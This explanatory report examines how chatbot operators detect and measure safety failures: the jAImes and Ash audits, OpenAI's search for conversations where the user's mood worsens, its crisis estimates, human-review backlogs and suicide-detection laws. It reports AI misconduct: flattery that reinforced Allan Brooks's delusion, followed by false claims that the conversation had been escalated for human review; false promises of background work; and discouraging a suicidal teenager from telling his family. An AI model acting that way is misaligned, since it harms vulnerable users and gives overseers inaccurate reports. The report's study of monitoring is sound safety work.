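The neurologists read every conversation in the sample but only 45 of the 224 in the flagged group. Lange alone read the other 179. At the sample's rate, 224 conversations would contain about nine factual errors that the neurologists considered critical, but they found only one in the flagged group. Lange may have set aside some errors that the neurologists would have confirmed. The neurologists could have tested this by reading a random selection of the 179.

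The review found one critical event per 45 conversations in the flagged group and one per 25 in the random sample. With so few events, the difference could easily be due to chance. But reviewers found critical errors of any kind no more often in flagged conversations than in those rated good. The flagged group was more useful for finding mishandled suicidal thoughts, since it contained all three known cases.

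The estimate of 72 also leaves out some conversations. The model rated 232 as less than good, but people reviewed only 224 conversations in all, so at least eight of the 232 had no human review.

Each sampled conversation had only one reader at first, and the neurologists jointly reassessed only those that this reader had marked as possibly critical. They would therefore have missed any error that the first reader overlooked. But "critical" covers everything from a lack of crisis help to a wrong workplace, so the estimate does not mean that 72 people came to harm. Users were anonymous, so nobody could find out what happened to them.

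The model's own ratings did not reveal the problem. It rated between 86% and 90% of conversations as good every month, but that share could stay this steady even if the model consistently missed problems.

#### Would a more sensitive detector have helped?

The failures involving the suicide disclosure and the drug errors happened at different stages. The audit found the disclosure, but it ran Mistral Medium on the log only once, after the 129 days were over. Nobody monitored conversations while they took place, so a more sensitive model would not have helped that user. A cautious detector that runs during the conversation, like the one Weber and colleagues propose, might have started the emergency response in time.

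The team revised the crisis protocol immediately after the analysis. When they reran the failed conversation, the chatbot followed the new protocol. The rerun confirms the repair for only that conversation, and other parts of the system had also changed by then.

The reviewing model had no threshold that could be lowered to catch the drug errors, since it gave only one of three ratings and a yes or no. A stricter prompt would probably have produced more flags, though not necessarily on these four conversations, because a model without information on which drug a product contains has no basis for flagging a confident answer about it. The reviewing model also came from the same company as the model that prepared the chatbot's answers, and models from one developer tend to share errors.

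Checking claims against a source looks more promising. A list of products and their ingredients would have exposed the confusion between levodopa and selegiline. Lange and colleagues attribute such errors to questions that went beyond the chatbot's documents, where the model supplied the missing information itself. A detector could therefore flag any statement about a medicine that the documents do not support.

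A cruder sentinel would flag every conversation about medicines. Mistral Medium assigned that topic to 45.7% of conversations, or about 930. If all of the estimated 72 misses were among them, reviewers would find one for every 13 conversations they read. The workload would be four times that of the original review, but at three minutes per conversation it would take about two and a half hours a week over the 129 days. Assuming that all the misses involve medicines is a strong assumption, because it extends a pattern in four errors to all the others. An operator could test it first by reading a random 100 of the 930.

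#### Who ran the jAImes audit

People who built and operate jAImes took part in the audit. Mardi founded and runs the company that built the chatbot under a paid contract, and wrote the chatbot's prompts and the instructions for the reviewing model. Another author, Jens Volkmann, is the unpaid president of the foundation that operates jAImes, and helped design the study. To limit their influence, the team left the final decisions on critical events to the two neurologists, who had no ties to the company or the foundation. Bias in the chatbot's favour is less of a concern for the least flattering result, because it came from the random sample, which the team could have left out.

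### The Ash audit

*Beyond Simulations* reports an audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health support chatbot from the American company Slingshot AI. The audit covered about ten times as many conversations as the jAImes study, but checked only whether Ash gave details of a crisis service to users who mentioned suicide or self-harm. It did not look for false or harmful statements in general.

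Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot itself should recognise a risk and refer the user to a service such as the American helpline 988. Separately, a live classifier screens the user's messages, with a sensitive first stage that passes possible risks to an LLM. If the LLM confirms a risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns. A user at risk goes without crisis resources only if both safeguards fail.

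The researchers drew 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to the use of their data. An LLM judge evaluated each conversation four times. If the judge flagged a conversation that the live classifier had not, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement. The judge had to flag a September conversation in at least one of the four runs, and a December conversation in at least three.

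| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge in enough runs | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Already caught by the live classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to the psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Suicide or self-harm content confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Ash had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

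Under the looser rule in September, the psychologists received four times as many conversations as in December, and 16% of them contained a real risk, compared with 51% in December. December's zero is weak evidence that Ash had improved, because under that month's stricter rule the psychologists did not read conversations that the judge flagged only once or twice, and these are likely to include the most ambiguous cases.

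All three failures concerned self-harm, not suicide. In the first, the user wrote only "SH" in the last message of the conversation, which the psychologists took as a possible reference to self-harm. In the second, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact someone but gave no helpline number. In the third, Ash talked a user through an urge to self-harm, again without giving a number. That user had received crisis resources a week earlier and later thanked Ash in a feedback comment. *Beyond Simulations* describes all three as edge cases, which seems fair for the first and third.

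#### What 3 out of 800 measures

The paper's main result is a failure rate of 0.38% for the two safeguards combined, or 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. The live classifier alone missed 80 confirmed cases, and the chatbot compensated for 77 of them.

An operator who took 0.38% as the classifier's miss rate would badly overestimate how well it detects cases. If all 456 cases it flagged were real, it caught 456 of 536 known cases, a sensitivity of 85%. But nobody checked the flagged cases, and if half were false alarms, its sensitivity on the known cases would be only 74%.

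The chatbot, Ash, sometimes responded correctly to signs of risk that the classifier missed. One user had explained a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts and colours for the level of risk. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not flag it, but Ash interpreted it correctly and provided crisis resources.

The figure of 0.38% is also too low as a failure rate for the whole system, because the 800 conversations include 264 in which the psychologists found no risk. The system could not fail to help a user who did not need help. Another version of *Beyond Simulations* defines the rate as a share of confirmed cases instead. The published counts give quite different rates, depending on what the three failures are divided by:

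| Three failures as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 conversations | 0.015% |
| The 800 that the judge flagged | 0.38% |
| The 80 confirmed cases plus all 456 classifier catches | 0.56% |
| The 80 confirmed cases alone | 3.75% |

The last rate is too high for the whole system because it excludes every user who saw the classifier's banner. Among known cases, the true rate is between 0.56% and 3.75%, depending on how many of the classifier's flags were correct. This range would be much narrower if the psychologists had read a random 100 of the 456.

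#### The other 19,200 conversations

The other 19,200 conversations, including any from December that the judge flagged in only one or two runs, did not meet the rule for flagging, and the psychologists did not read a sample of them. The paper notes that its failure rate is therefore a lower bound. But its discussion also gives the rate of missed suicide risk as 0 out of 20,000, when the psychologists had read fewer than 350 conversations. If 1 in 200 of the 19,200 contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, there would be 96 more cases, more than the 80 that the psychologists confirmed. Ash may have responded well to all of them, but the audit does not show whether it did. If the psychologists had read a random 300 of these conversations and found no such cases, the upper limit on the share of cases would have been about 1%, or 192 conversations.

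The judge was also less sensitive than it could have been. Its prompt describes false positives as "deeply harmful" because an unnecessary crisis message can distress users and damage their trust. That caution makes sense in a live detector, but the judge was run on old conversations and its flags never reached the users, so a false positive would only have taken up a psychologist's time. The prompt also instructed the judge not to flag urges to self-harm that a user was resisting and had ways of coping with. The user who talked through such an urge with Ash nearly fits that description, so the judge may not have flagged similar conversations.

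*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) also does not measure how many risky replies its AI judge missed. Its researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to score ChatGPT's replies to health questions from real users in four countries. They then examined replies that the judge had scored as risky, which also served as a check on its precision. They acknowledge that this check does not cover missed replies, and argue that misses would only make their estimates conservative. That is true for a count of confirmed cases but not for comparisons, because a judge that misses more problems in one language or on one subject could make the riskier group look safer.

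#### What counts as a proper response

The failure rates of Ash and jAImes are not comparable because their assessments used different standards. The Ash audit counted a response as successful if the user received crisis resources. The neurologists who assessed jAImes classed two replies as critical failures even though both included emergency contacts. By the Ash standard, jAImes would have failed one of its three users with suicidal thoughts instead of all three.

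Reviewers can apply a simple standard consistently, but it may be a poor measure of whether the user got help. Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, notes that there is little evidence that displaying a helpline is effective. According to Insel in *Chatbot Safety*, about a third of users in the only study of the question said they would follow up the referral, and nobody checked how many did.

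#### Who ran the Ash audit

Four of the paper's six authors worked for Slingshot AI, and the other two were at Northwestern University and New York University. The company has a commercial interest in a low failure rate. It had raised $93 million from investors by July 2025, according to its press release *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*. In its presentation to the US Food and Drug Administration, the company quoted its advice to users that Ash "isn't built for crisis situations", but the audit shows that people in distress use it anyway.

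Insel called the results reassuring but pointed out that nobody knows what the judge missed. The press release lists Insel as a member of Slingshot's advisory board, a role the column does not mention.

People without access to a company's logs can test its chatbot with conversations of their own. For Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), researchers posed as teenagers on several apps, including Alongside, which American schools provide to their pupils. Alongside's detector labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", so a counsellor who relied on the label could have overlooked it. In other simulated crises, a member of staff phoned the supposed pupil's guardian within 15 minutes. Tests like these can reveal misses that the operator has not noticed or published, but they can't show how often real users encounter them. Common Sense Media's funders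 include makers of some of the products it evaluates, although it states that they have no say in the results.

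## Reports from large chatbot operators, documented cases and human review

Auditors of jAImes and Ash could look for particular failures because each chatbot had one main purpose. People use ChatGPT for almost anything, so OpenAI cannot list in advance every way a reply might go wrong. The company has published a method for finding failures it did not expect, along with estimates of how many users show signs of a mental health crisis. Outsiders can check little of this work because they cannot see the conversation logs.

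### Looking for conversations in which the user's mood worsens

In OpenAI's method, Sheahan first had LLM judges search past conversations for signs that the user was becoming more upset, frustrated or discouraged. The judges then assessed whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, and quoted the evidence. Finally, models grouped the findings by theme. The search covered only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

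In one conversation, a user had felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake, using out-of-date sources. When the user objected, it replied that there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the area. In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours before ChatGPT admitted this. The false statements in both conversations look ordinary without the user's later messages.

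Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's written rules for its models. Mood is therefore a useful clue but a weak filter. Suppose the mood worsens in 5% of 100,000 conversations, and 1% of the others break a rule:

| | Conversations | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Mood worsens | 5,000 | 100 (2%) |
| Mood does not worsen | 95,000 | 950 (1%) |

Even if the judges recognised every violation they read, they would find only 100 of the 1,050, or just under 10%. If the mood worsened in 20% of conversations, they would find a third of the violations. The method is better for discovering new kinds of failure than for counting failures, since one example may be enough to reveal a fault that affects many users.

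The true difference between the two groups may also be smaller than a factor of two. Annoyed users often point out what went wrong, as with the Excel macro, so the judges may have found a larger share of the violations in that group. People could check the replies in a random sample from each group, without relying on users' complaints, to measure how much of the difference comes from these hints.

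### Severity scores and stronger judges

Sheahan tested the judges on a separate set of conversations, some from real use and others from testers who had tried to provoke bad behaviour. The judges scored each problem from 0 (nothing wrong) to 7 (most severe), and Sheahan compared the scores with human experts' labels. GPT-5's scores were closest to the experts', followed by those of two older models, o3 and o1. GPT-5 also had the highest F1, mainly because it missed fewer problems. Letting a judge reason for longer also improved its severity scores, but using a stronger model improved them more.

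The test set contained more problems than real traffic by design, so F1 would be lower on the full log, though the judges may well rank in the same order. The scores also depend on what the experts noticed. If an expert believed a false answer, a judge that accepted it would have counted as correct.

As a further check, Sheahan compared the judges' findings with known differences between models. The judges flagged fewer untrue statements from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o but more problems with tone, which matched complaints that GPT-5 was less warm. For GPT-5.1, they found improvements in honesty and in following instructions. This is good evidence that the judges can detect differences already known from users and OpenAI's own tests, but weaker evidence that they can detect failures nobody had reported.

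### When a bad answer pleases the user

If a chatbot wrongly tells a traveller that a yellow fever vaccine works by the next day, the traveller will probably leave the conversation relieved, so a search for conversations in which the user's mood worsens would miss the error.

The search can miss harm to other people for the same reason. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT repeatedly helped a user with tactics for making a girl cry. The judge found the conversation because the user became anxious about whether she would reply. If the tactics had worked, the user might have been pleased and the search might have missed the conversation. Sheahan also describes a possible gift-card scam as a lucky catch. The user wanted help with a message asking someone for money, and the judge took the distress in that message as the user's own.

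Flattery is harder still to detect from users' reactions, because users may prefer it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI tested on some of its users in April 2025. These users preferred its replies and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the new version was too eager to validate people, but OpenAI released it anyway. Other users immediately complained about the flattery, and within two days OpenAI decided to withdraw the update. Its staff concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

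A search for worsening moods would probably have found some of those complaints, but not the users who believed the flattery. OpenAI went back to its March version, which chief executive Sam Altman considered too flattering as well. To find flattering replies, an operator needs a detector that judges replies regardless of how users reacted, and a random sample of conversations with satisfied users.

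### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many people showed certain signs of risk in their conversations during a week. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users:

| Sign of risk | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
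| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Later reports give larger numbers. For example, Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applies the same 0.15% to 900 million users, which raises the number in the second row to more than 1.35 million. This calculation assumes the share stayed at 0.15% while the service grew and its models changed.

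The estimates came from a statistical sample of conversations. According to Briefly's *More than a million people every week show suicidal intent*, OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are difficult to detect or measure and called the analysis initial. The company has since said that the estimates may change significantly. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for *The Observer*, reports that OpenAI had not disclosed how it defined or detected delusions linked to AI. Members of the company's expert council on well-being did not know how it arrived at the figure for psychosis and mania.

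Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell how accurate the figures are. Chance variation in the sample may not be a large problem. If OpenAI had sampled 100,000 users and found 70 with signs of psychosis or mania, the 95% interval would be about 440,000 to 710,000 people worldwide.

Detector errors could matter more. Suppose the 560,000 is an uncorrected count of flagged users. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.035% of users, half of the flags would be false, leaving 280,000 real cases. If it made no false flags but missed half of the real cases, the true number would be 1.12 million. To show that the false positive rate was below 0.035%, OpenAI would have needed to test about 8,600 users without the condition and find no false flags.

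Counting people instead of conversations raises the false positive rate, because each person has many conversations that could be wrongly flagged. If each person has 20 conversations a week and the detector wrongly flags one conversation in 100,000, counting everyone with at least one flag would wrongly include about 0.02% of users each week, or 160,000 people out of 800 million. Reviewers can reduce this error by reading the flagged conversations in the sample, although clinicians may disagree about who is at risk.

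All three estimates describe users, so they do not show how often ChatGPT responded badly. To measure that, OpenAI ran an automated evaluation on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. According to Briefly, the updated GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of cases, up from 77% for the previous version. Applying the remaining 9% to the 1.2 million people in the table would be wrong because the evaluation used a set of test cases, and real conversations may be easier or harder. The measured improvement also depends on the accuracy of the automated grader, which could miss the same subtle failures in both versions.

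### The Allan Brooks conversation

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the world's fate depended on him. Brooks had no history of mental illness. The conversation lasted about 300 hours and ran to more than a million words. Steven Adler, who had previously worked on safety at OpenAI, analysed it with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

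When Adler ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers on the log, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. The classifiers judge the chatbot's behaviour, such as whether it validates a user too much, so they do not depend on the user becoming unhappy. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that this signal had been "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, however, says it is unclear whether OpenAI was running such classifiers on conversations at the time. The test therefore shows that OpenAI had tools that could detect the behaviour, but not that anyone received a warning and ignored it.

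#### What one conversation can measure

Adler chose the conversation because ChatGPT was already known to have behaved badly in it. A good detector would produce repeated flags there, but so would one that flagged every compliment. To find the false positive rate, someone would need to run the same classifiers on ordinary conversations, including long and enthusiastic ones about a new business or a novel.

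The number of flagged messages required to flag a conversation also matters. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of the chatbot's messages in a delusional conversation and 5% in an ordinary one, and its errors are independent. If one flagged message is enough, 64% of ordinary conversations with 20 chatbot messages will reach the reviewers. Requiring at least 10 of the 20 messages to be flagged would eliminate almost all of these false alarms and still catch nearly every delusional conversation.

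Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a classifier may flag most of the replies in a conversation for the same harmless reason. An operator should choose the rule using labelled conversations and test it on others, without splitting any conversation between the two sets. A million-word log from one user contains thousands of messages but counts as only one case.

The Brooks log is also not enough to estimate how many similar cases the classifiers would miss. The chatbot's exaggerated praise in that log may be easier to detect than calm agreement with a false belief. A better test would cover several kinds of delusion and include conversations in which the user never realises anything is wrong.

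#### False promises to report the problem

Brooks eventually realised that ChatGPT had misled him and asked it to report what had happened. ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI. It later said it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was marked for human review. These claims were false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether automatic systems had flagged a conversation.

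A simple detector could find many such claims. On a service where the chatbot has no reporting function, any sincere statement that it has just sent a report is false. The operator could search for phrases about escalating the conversation or submitting flags, then have an LLM judge remove quotations and fiction. This would require no medical knowledge or web search. If the operator later gave the chatbot a reporting function, the detector would have to check each claim against the record of reports.

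Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team. He described serious psychological harm, offered the full transcript and asked the team to pass the case to its safety or legal staff. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and how to manage its memories. The next gave general advice about false answers. He sent more excerpts, but after several emails he still had no sign that anyone able to change the system had read them.

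A detailed user complaint is rare and likely to be worth reading, so it should be one of the easiest flags to act on. This one failed because support staff did not pass it to the right people. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

### What OpenAI was not searching for

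Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when the Brooks conversation took place, OpenAI's investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company had not yet begun to search its logs for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Its leaders learned of a change in ChatGPT's behaviour partly from emails in March 2025 in which people described extraordinary conversations with it.

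Lowering the thresholds of the existing detectors would have done little to find delusional conversations. A fraud detector with a lower threshold would send reviewers more possible fraud, but would find a delusional conversation only by accident. A detector that checked for something broader, such as whether the chatbot was encouraging an implausible belief, would have had a better chance. So would reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations, if enough conversations were affected.

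Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of those who died was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in April 2025. ChatGPT sometimes suggested that he call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and, near the end, gave him dangerous information. A detector that checked only whether the user had received crisis resources could have marked this conversation as safe, so a detector would also need to look for harmful statements, even after a correct referral.

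After Raine's parents sued in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It later said it had made them more reliable. By November 2025, the company was also searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

Case collections have grown since then. The Pulitzer Center counts at least 26 lawsuits and reported cases of death or serious psychiatric harm involving several companies' chatbots, and a support group has collected 376 self-reported cases. These counts cannot be used to calculate a rate, because they depend on who comes forward and may include the same person twice. They can also miss cases in which nobody recognises the chatbot's role. One man went into psychiatric care in April 2025 after long conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, but nobody connected the two for months.

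The same investigation describes tests by doctoral researcher Luke Nicholls in which a simulated user became increasingly delusional. Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro reinforced the delusions, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 responded more safely as the conversation grew more disturbing. Grok often treated alarming messages as role-play without checking. An automated detector that ignores anything resembling role-play could make the same mistake. Including such conversations in a small random sample for human review would help the operator find out whether it does.

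### Backlogs and delays in human review

According to the news site Storyboard18, OpenAI's automated systems pass possible threats of violence to human reviewers, who can alert the police if they believe the danger is immediate. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. Sarah, who did this work, felt as if she were reading people's diaries for a living.

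Reviewers cannot practically read every conversation. By OpenAI's estimates, 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning each week. Spending three minutes on one conversation for each of them would take 60,000 hours, which is full-time work for 1,500 reviewers, even with a detector that made no false flags. If only one flag in ten were correct, the work would take 15,000 reviewers.

A smaller shortage of reviewers can still cause long delays. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 conversations a day and the team can read 900. The backlog grows by 100 a day and reaches 9,000 after 90 days. If the team reads them in order, a conversation flagged on day 90 waits ten days. Hiring enough people to read 1,000 a day would stop the backlog from growing, but newly flagged conversations would still wait nine days. To shorten the wait, the team would have to read more than 1,000 a day.

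Reviewing the most serious cases first shortens the wait for urgent ones if the detector recognises them. A message that refers to suicide in coded language may get a low severity score and stay at the bottom of the queue. The operator can estimate how often this happens by having the team also review a random sample of low-scoring flags.

Delay matters less when the aim is to correct the chatbot. If 500 flagged conversations show the same fault, reviewers may need to read only a few to understand it. An LLM can group similar conversations so that reviewers read fewer of them, which also limits their exposure to distressing material. Someone who is in danger now needs a quick response, so automatically changing the chatbot's behaviour may help more than waiting for human review. OpenAI, for example, routes sensitive messages to models that it considers safer.

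### When a flag leads to a parent or the police

A flag can lead to a review, a message to a parent or a call to the police. The action should depend on how much harm it would do if the flag were wrong. An unnecessary review takes a few minutes and intrudes on the user's privacy, while an unnecessary police visit could put someone in danger. Storyboard18 reports critics' fears of "swatting", in which a false report sends armed police to an innocent person's home.

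Even a very accurate referral process can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 800 million users reveal a real plan for violence, and the detector and reviewers together refer 80 of them to the police. If they also refer one in every million other users by mistake, the police receive about 800 false reports, and only about 9% of all referrals are correct. Reviewers need to look for specific evidence, such as a named target and a date, before they treat a flag as an emergency.

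Too much caution about alerting the authorities can also have serious consequences. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, victims' families filed seven lawsuits alleging that OpenAI had flagged an account but failed to alert the authorities. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that Altman has apologised publicly and that OpenAI says it has strengthened its referral rules. If the allegation is correct, the failure was in deciding what to do after the account was flagged, and a more sensitive detector would not have helped.

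OpenAI also introduced alerts for parents whose children indicate that they plan to harm themselves. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report that found these safeguards had failed to alert parents. An alert has to pass through several stages, and cases can be lost at each one. If a detector catches 90% of cases, reviewers confirm 90% of those, and 90% of the resulting alerts reach a parent, parents hear about only 73% of cases. More than half of the missed cases would be lost after detection, so testing the detector alone would not reveal them.

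### Privacy when people read conversations

Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real conversations, sometimes in full, which users may not expect. The contractors rate replies to help improve ChatGPT, so their number doesn't show how many people review safety flags, but the privacy risk is similar. They do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, although it acknowledges that some sensitive details get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

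Removing names may not be enough to make a conversation anonymous, because someone's job, town and medical history can together identify them. Reviewers may need to read much of a conversation to judge a delusion that developed over weeks, which makes it harder to protect the user's identity.

Automated summaries reduce how much people have to read, but they can introduce errors. OpenAI uses safety summaries to give ChatGPT relevant context in sensitive conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, the accuracy average could mean that every summary scored 4 or 5, or that about 16% scored 1 and the rest scored 5. The operator needs to know how many summaries were seriously wrong, because a false statement that someone had planned suicide could affect later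 decisions about that person.

### Laws that require suicide-risk detection

Nearly a dozen US states have recently passed laws that require operators of companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and direct users to crisis services. Hanson writes in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that state attorneys general usually enforce these laws. Individuals can also sue in California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington.

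These requirements concern what users disclose. An operator could detect every mention of suicide and still fail to notice that its chatbot was encouraging a delusion or giving false medical advice. For example, ChatGPT praised Brooks's supposed discovery for weeks, which a detector for suicidal thoughts is not designed to catch.

Several of the laws require "evidence-based methods", but operators do not know what will satisfy a regulator. Connecticut instead requires "clinical best practices and expertise", which is also open to interpretation. Hanson, writing for the Future of Privacy Forum, knows of no highly accurate, widely validated method that could predict suicide or self-harm on a large scale outside strict clinical settings. In one research method, people complete short surveys throughout the day, so it depends on their willingness to answer. Researchers also disagree about which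 signals best predict danger.

LLMs handle explicit statements of suicidal intent better than vague ones. In one test Hanson describes, a user wrote about wondering about death but not about how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated the message as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. A more sensitive detector might catch such messages, but it would also flag more genuine questions about philosophy. None of the laws sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation.

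#### Why the number of referrals can mislead

Most of these laws also require operators to publish or report how many users they refer to crisis services. This count is hard to interpret without error rates. In the earlier example of a log with 1,000 real problems, the looser threshold flagged 20,880 conversations and the stricter one flagged 1,599. If every flag led to a referral, an operator using the looser threshold would report about 13 times as many referrals as one using the stricter threshold, for the same users. Of the 19,281 additional referrals, 300 would be real cases and the rest would be false positives.

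Hanson warns that too many false reports could overwhelm reporting systems and divert resources from research. Penalties for missed cases could make this worse if they encouraged operators to refer almost everyone who mentioned death. A regulator could learn more by also asking what share of a random sample of referrals were correct, and how many cases were found in a sample of unflagged conversations.

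#### Detecting risk while keeping less data

Privacy laws often require companies to collect and keep no more personal data than they need, a principle called data minimisation. Detection can conflict with this principle because an operator has to analyse sensitive messages to infer that someone may be suicidal, and the inference can itself count as health data under laws such as Washington's My Health My Data Act. Oregon's detection law covers signs of intent to self-harm, and finding these may require more inference than looking for explicit statements.

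Removing identifying details can also make detection harder. A US health privacy rule allows organisations to treat data as anonymous after they remove 18 kinds of identifier. Hanson notes that this can strip out context that a model needs to learn. Organisations can instead have an expert assess the risk of someone identifying the people in the data. This can preserve more context, but a language model may be able to recognise a person from distinctive details in the text.

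If users can withdraw consent, those at risk may be more likely to do so. Suppose 0.1% of users are at risk. If half of them withhold their data but only 10% of other users do, the share at risk in the remaining data falls to about 0.056%. An operator unaware of this would underestimate the share by about 44%. The same bias could affect OpenAI's search for worsening moods, since it includes only users who allow the company to use their conversations. Comparing the total number of flags for users who share their data and users who withhold it would help only if the law allowed the operator to run the detector on both groups.

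Measuring misses adds to the conflict, because it requires reading conversations that gave no sign of a problem. An operator can do this without keeping the entire log. It can draw a small random sample soon after the conversations take place, remove personal details, have reviewers label it, and then delete the text, keeping only the verdicts, the detector's scores and the version numbers. However, nobody can later apply a new detector to the deleted conversations, so evidence of any harm the reviewers did not know to look for would be lost.
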